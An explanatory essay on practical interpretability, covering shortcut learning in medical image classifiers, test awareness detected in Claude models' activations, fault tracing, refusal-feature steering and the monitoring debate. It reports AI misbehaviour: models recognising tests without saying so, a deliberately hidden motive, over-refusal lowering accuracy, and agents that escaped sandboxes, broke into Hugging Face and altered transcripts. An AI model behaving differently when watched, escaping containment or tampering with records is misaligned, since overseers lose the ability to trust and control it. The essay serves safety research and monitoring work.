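In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They trained networks as published studies had, with positive images from one source and negative images from another. The networks ranked a positive image above a negative one about 99% of the time on new images from the same sources, but less than 80% of the time on images from elsewhere.

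DeGrave and his colleagues used saliency maps to find out why. They also trained a second network to alter an X-ray until such a system would classify it as positive or negative. Both methods pointed to the lungs in some images, but also to the image borders, the position of the shoulders, and the letters that radiographers place beside a patient to mark left and right. Because the two sources differed in these details, a network could use them to identify an image's source, and so its label. Swapping the letters between images changed the networks' predictions, which is better evidence that the networks relied on the letters than a saliency map alone.

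Testing at other hospitals had already exposed the failure. The internal analysis showed why it happened, which makes it possible to predict that such a network will do badly wherever the conventions for letters or positioning differ. This is close to what Yuille and Liu meant by knowing a system's failure modes.

DeGrave and other colleagues later audited five skin-cancer classifiers, some already available to the public. A generative network altered each picture so that the classifier rated it more or less likely to be malignant, and dermatologists described what had changed. Some changes made medical sense, such as darker pigment in the lesion. Others involved the texture of the surrounding skin or the colour balance of the photograph.

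Doctors can also find a shortcut without looking inside the model. In 2019 Julia Winkler and colleagues suspected that the ink surgeons use to mark suspicious moles might mislead a classifier approved for sale in Europe. They photographed the same lesions with and without ink. The system wrongly flagged 17 of 107 harmless moles without ink and 58 with it. When they cropped the ink out of the pictures, it flagged only 3. This experiment took less effort and was more conclusive than most internal analysis, but it depended on someone already suspecting the ink.

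### Signs of test awareness that outputs missed

Companies test language models in simulated situations before release, but good behaviour there means little if it depends on the model recognizing a test. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Neel Nanda says that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's tests but was also much better than earlier models at recognizing them. Researchers recorded the model's activity on one prompt about being in a test and another about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activity during the tests. According to Anthropic's system card, the report that accompanies a new model, the model then misbehaved in some cases, though generally no more than earlier Claude models.

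In that case the model's written reasoning had often mentioned the test. With Claude Opus 4.6 the writing could be silent when the internal activity was not, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report. Their method uses two further copies of the language model. The first turns a list of internal activity, h, into a short text. The second sees only the text and tries to rebuild the list, giving ĥ. Training rewards texts that lead to a good reconstruction, measured by

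1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activity. The score is 0 if the second copy always guesses the average and 1 if it rebuilds the activity perfectly. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation in activity did not survive the trip through words.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the main results. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the texts the autoencoders produced showed signs that Claude was aware of being tested 16% of the time, although Claude's own output never mentioned it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems that companies use to measure programming ability, the figure was 26%. In real conversations, it was below 1%.

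To get these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the activity at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if a grader flagged even one of the 50 texts. A grader that wrongly flagged one text in 200 would therefore misclassify about 22% of transcripts. The low figure for real conversations suggests that such errors are much rarer than that, at least on ordinary text. On coding tests, however, the texts may describe the test-like format without revealing anything the model concluded from it. The researchers wrote their grading instructions to exclude such descriptions, and they found that making the tests more realistic lowered the figure. This is reasonable evidence of test awareness, though nobody can check it against the model's actual state.

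A developer who knows about a model's test awareness knows that good test results may not carry over to real use, but still doesn't know from this what the model will do there.

Anthropic also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had deliberately trained to have one hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated investigator that had the texts but not the training data identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% when it used other interpretability tools.

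Investigators of a far more serious failure had no such tool. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, worked from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had made small-scale alterations to about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It could not query the main model, and neither its report nor OpenAI's mentions interpretability. OpenAI believes that its existing monitor of written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. The monitor wasn't running, so the first improvement to make was evidently to turn on this simpler tool.

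### Faults traced and features adjusted

Internal analysis has more often helped engineers find the cause of a fault than repair the part responsible. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Testing had revealed this behaviour but not its cause. The texts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated repeatedly mentioned the foreign language long before the model used it, and sometimes before the question contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

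A second investigation shows that the cause of a behaviour can matter as much as the behaviour itself. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which might look like deception. The texts suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that figure. They referred to deception only at the moment the model gave its answer. A separate method, which traces how features influence the output, also found the earlier calculation.

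Adjusting a feature can have a large effect on a model's accuracy. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test of Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions. The model answered all of them correctly, but when each question came with a statement that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Researchers traced the drop to features for harm and refusal that together drew attention away from the correct answer. Turning down a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

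This is an impressive test of an explanation, but it would be unwelcome as a repair because the model would help people who had just stated a harmful purpose. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary and used it to study how models withhold answers.

Turning up a refusal feature also has drawbacks. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft did this in 2024 with a small model, Phi-3 Mini. It resisted more attempts to extract harmful answers but did worse on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. The same trade-off appeared in Whisper, where a moderate adjustment reduced false detections with little downside, but a stronger one ruined transcription.

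Some edits also work only part of the time. Opus 4.6 normally finished a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a text description of the model's activity and replaced every reference to rabbits with one to mice. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activity and added the difference to the model. The rhyme changed in about half the attempts, and some of the new endings were odd.

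The best recorded repair was made on a much smaller system. In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell nurses from professors by their biographies, using data in which every nurse was a woman and every professor a man. The classifier was only 62% accurate on balanced data because it had largely learned gender. The researchers read through the features it relied on and removed those about gender. Accuracy rose to 88%, and to 93% after some retraining, as good as a classifier trained on balanced data. They needed no extra examples to find the fault, but they knew it concerned gender, and the features happened to separate gender cleanly from profession.

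In most of the other cases, engineers use what they find inside a network to decide how to correct the training data, crop the images or retrain, rather than editing the network directly. The builders of a pedestrian detector would have made a similar repair by adding pictures of lamp posts to its training data.

### The dispute over aims

Researchers disagree about whether results like these are steps towards a full explanation or the most that anyone should expect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for the more ambitious view in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared the goal to a highly precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and bet that a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models would arrive within five to ten years. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model and was beginning to trace circuits.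 In one such circuit, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin.

Amodei thought time was short because he expected extremely capable systems as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it unacceptable to depend on them without understanding how they work. He hoped that seeing inside a model would let developers block every method of tricking it, instead of discovering the methods one by one. He also admitted that 30 million features might be a small fraction of the total, and that a complete list would not by itself improve safety.

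A month earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had published a test of whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. Simple probes on the model's raw activity did very well. Probes that used the autoencoder's features did worse on the unfamiliar requests, and the team gave its work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* adds that autoencoders had looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data until simpler methods achieved similar results. The two studies share several researchers, so they are not fully independent.

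Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott criticized the whole search for mechanisms in their May 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. The essay lists a decade of methods that attracted excitement and then disappointed. One example is a study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. Researchers spent months working out how it picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, but their explanation held only partly when they changed the answer labels.

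Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that the behaviour of a large model, which may take up a terabyte, can be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They would have researchers study patterns across many units and control those directly, much as meteorologists predict storms without following molecules. Hendrycks had helped develop such methods, which he calls representation engineering.

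This is Lillicrap and Kording's argument applied to policy, and the modular addition network is again a counterexample for at least one simple task. The alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend is also a kind of interpretability, and it includes interventions like subtracting the internal representation of "you're in a test" from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

By the end of the year, Google DeepMind's team had largely accepted the practical half of this criticism. Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they were moving from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where they could measure success on current models. In his talk, Nanda still favoured autoencoders for suggesting unexpected explanations, but not for detecting or changing a known concept. He advised colleagues to explore freely for about two weeks, then find an objective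 task that would show whether they had learned anything true and useful.

One reader commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that nobody can identify the uses of the most important breakthroughs in advance. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would lead to, especially before they had developed them. The comparison is fair, but it does not help a laboratory choose among ambitious projects, many of which will never lead to a comparable breakthrough.

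Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities, as Jack Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly tried to decompose models fully into understandable components, but now concentrates on work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Tools of this kind already support monitors that Anthropic runs on its production models, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

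Lindsey's reasons are mostly about need. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only their words will miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic also has real incidents to investigate, including attacks by its models on outside systems.

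Amodei had also set a goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The new priorities keep this goal but drop, at least for now, the goal of a scan that would fully reveal a model's workings. In December 2026, interpretability was still some way from reliably detecting most problems.

### Warnings in place of explanations

The new work mainly serves the demand that failures be predictable, but in a weaker form. Vision researchers hoped to determine from a system's structure which inputs it would get wrong. A monitor instead raises an alarm when something resembling a known problem appears inside the model, often while the model is already acting. Finding the cause of a fault helps developers repair it, usually through the training data. Design insight has become a by-product, and understanding human or animal perception is not a goal, although Lindsey's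 team still does some basic research on how models think and generalize.

The argument for settling for this is largely practical. Builders of HOG and SIFT systems couldn't say which pedestrians their detectors would miss either, but they still improved the detectors. Doctors use many tests whose mechanisms they can't fully explain. A monitor can also take little compute to run. Google DeepMind has put simple probes for detecting misuse into public versions of Gemini, and its researchers found that combining probes with a language model that reads the text gave good accuracy with little compute. Several imperfect safeguards that fail in different ways can catch more than any one of them. Nanda argues that when a model does something alarming, such as adding a security flaw to monitoring code, people will need a rigorous account of whether it was confused or something worse. An investigation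 can provide that account without explaining every weight.

The opposing argument begins with rare failures. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of dangerous transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that one transcript in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million transcripts, it will find 90 dangerous ones and miss 10. It will also raise 9,999 false alarms, so someone has to check about 112 alarms to find each real case. Developers can't measure these rates properly if they have few genuine examples. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more generally that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

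Text translations also sometimes invent things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check statements about the input against the input itself, but there is nothing comparable for checking statements about the model's reasoning. They put more trust in broad themes that recur at several points, but they tested this rule only on statements about the input. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of the activity produced a given statement, so the method neither explains the mechanism nor provides a dependable monitor. The language-switching case partly answers this objection, because the texts led researchers to faulty data that anyone could then inspect. But researchers can't follow up every alarm this way when monitoring millions of conversations.

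Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, argues that putting a language model's lists of numbers into words always loses something, so a safeguard that depends on the words can't be completely sound, however good the translation. He would restrict what a model can affect, whatever its activity appears to mean. In taint tracking, for example, the computer labels all data that a model has produced and stops that data from reaching chosen parts of the system, such as passwords or security settings. An engineer can specify such a rule in advance and check that it holds, which is the kind of assurance that vision researchers wanted from explicit parts. The rule limits the damage from a failure but doesn't explain why the failure happened.
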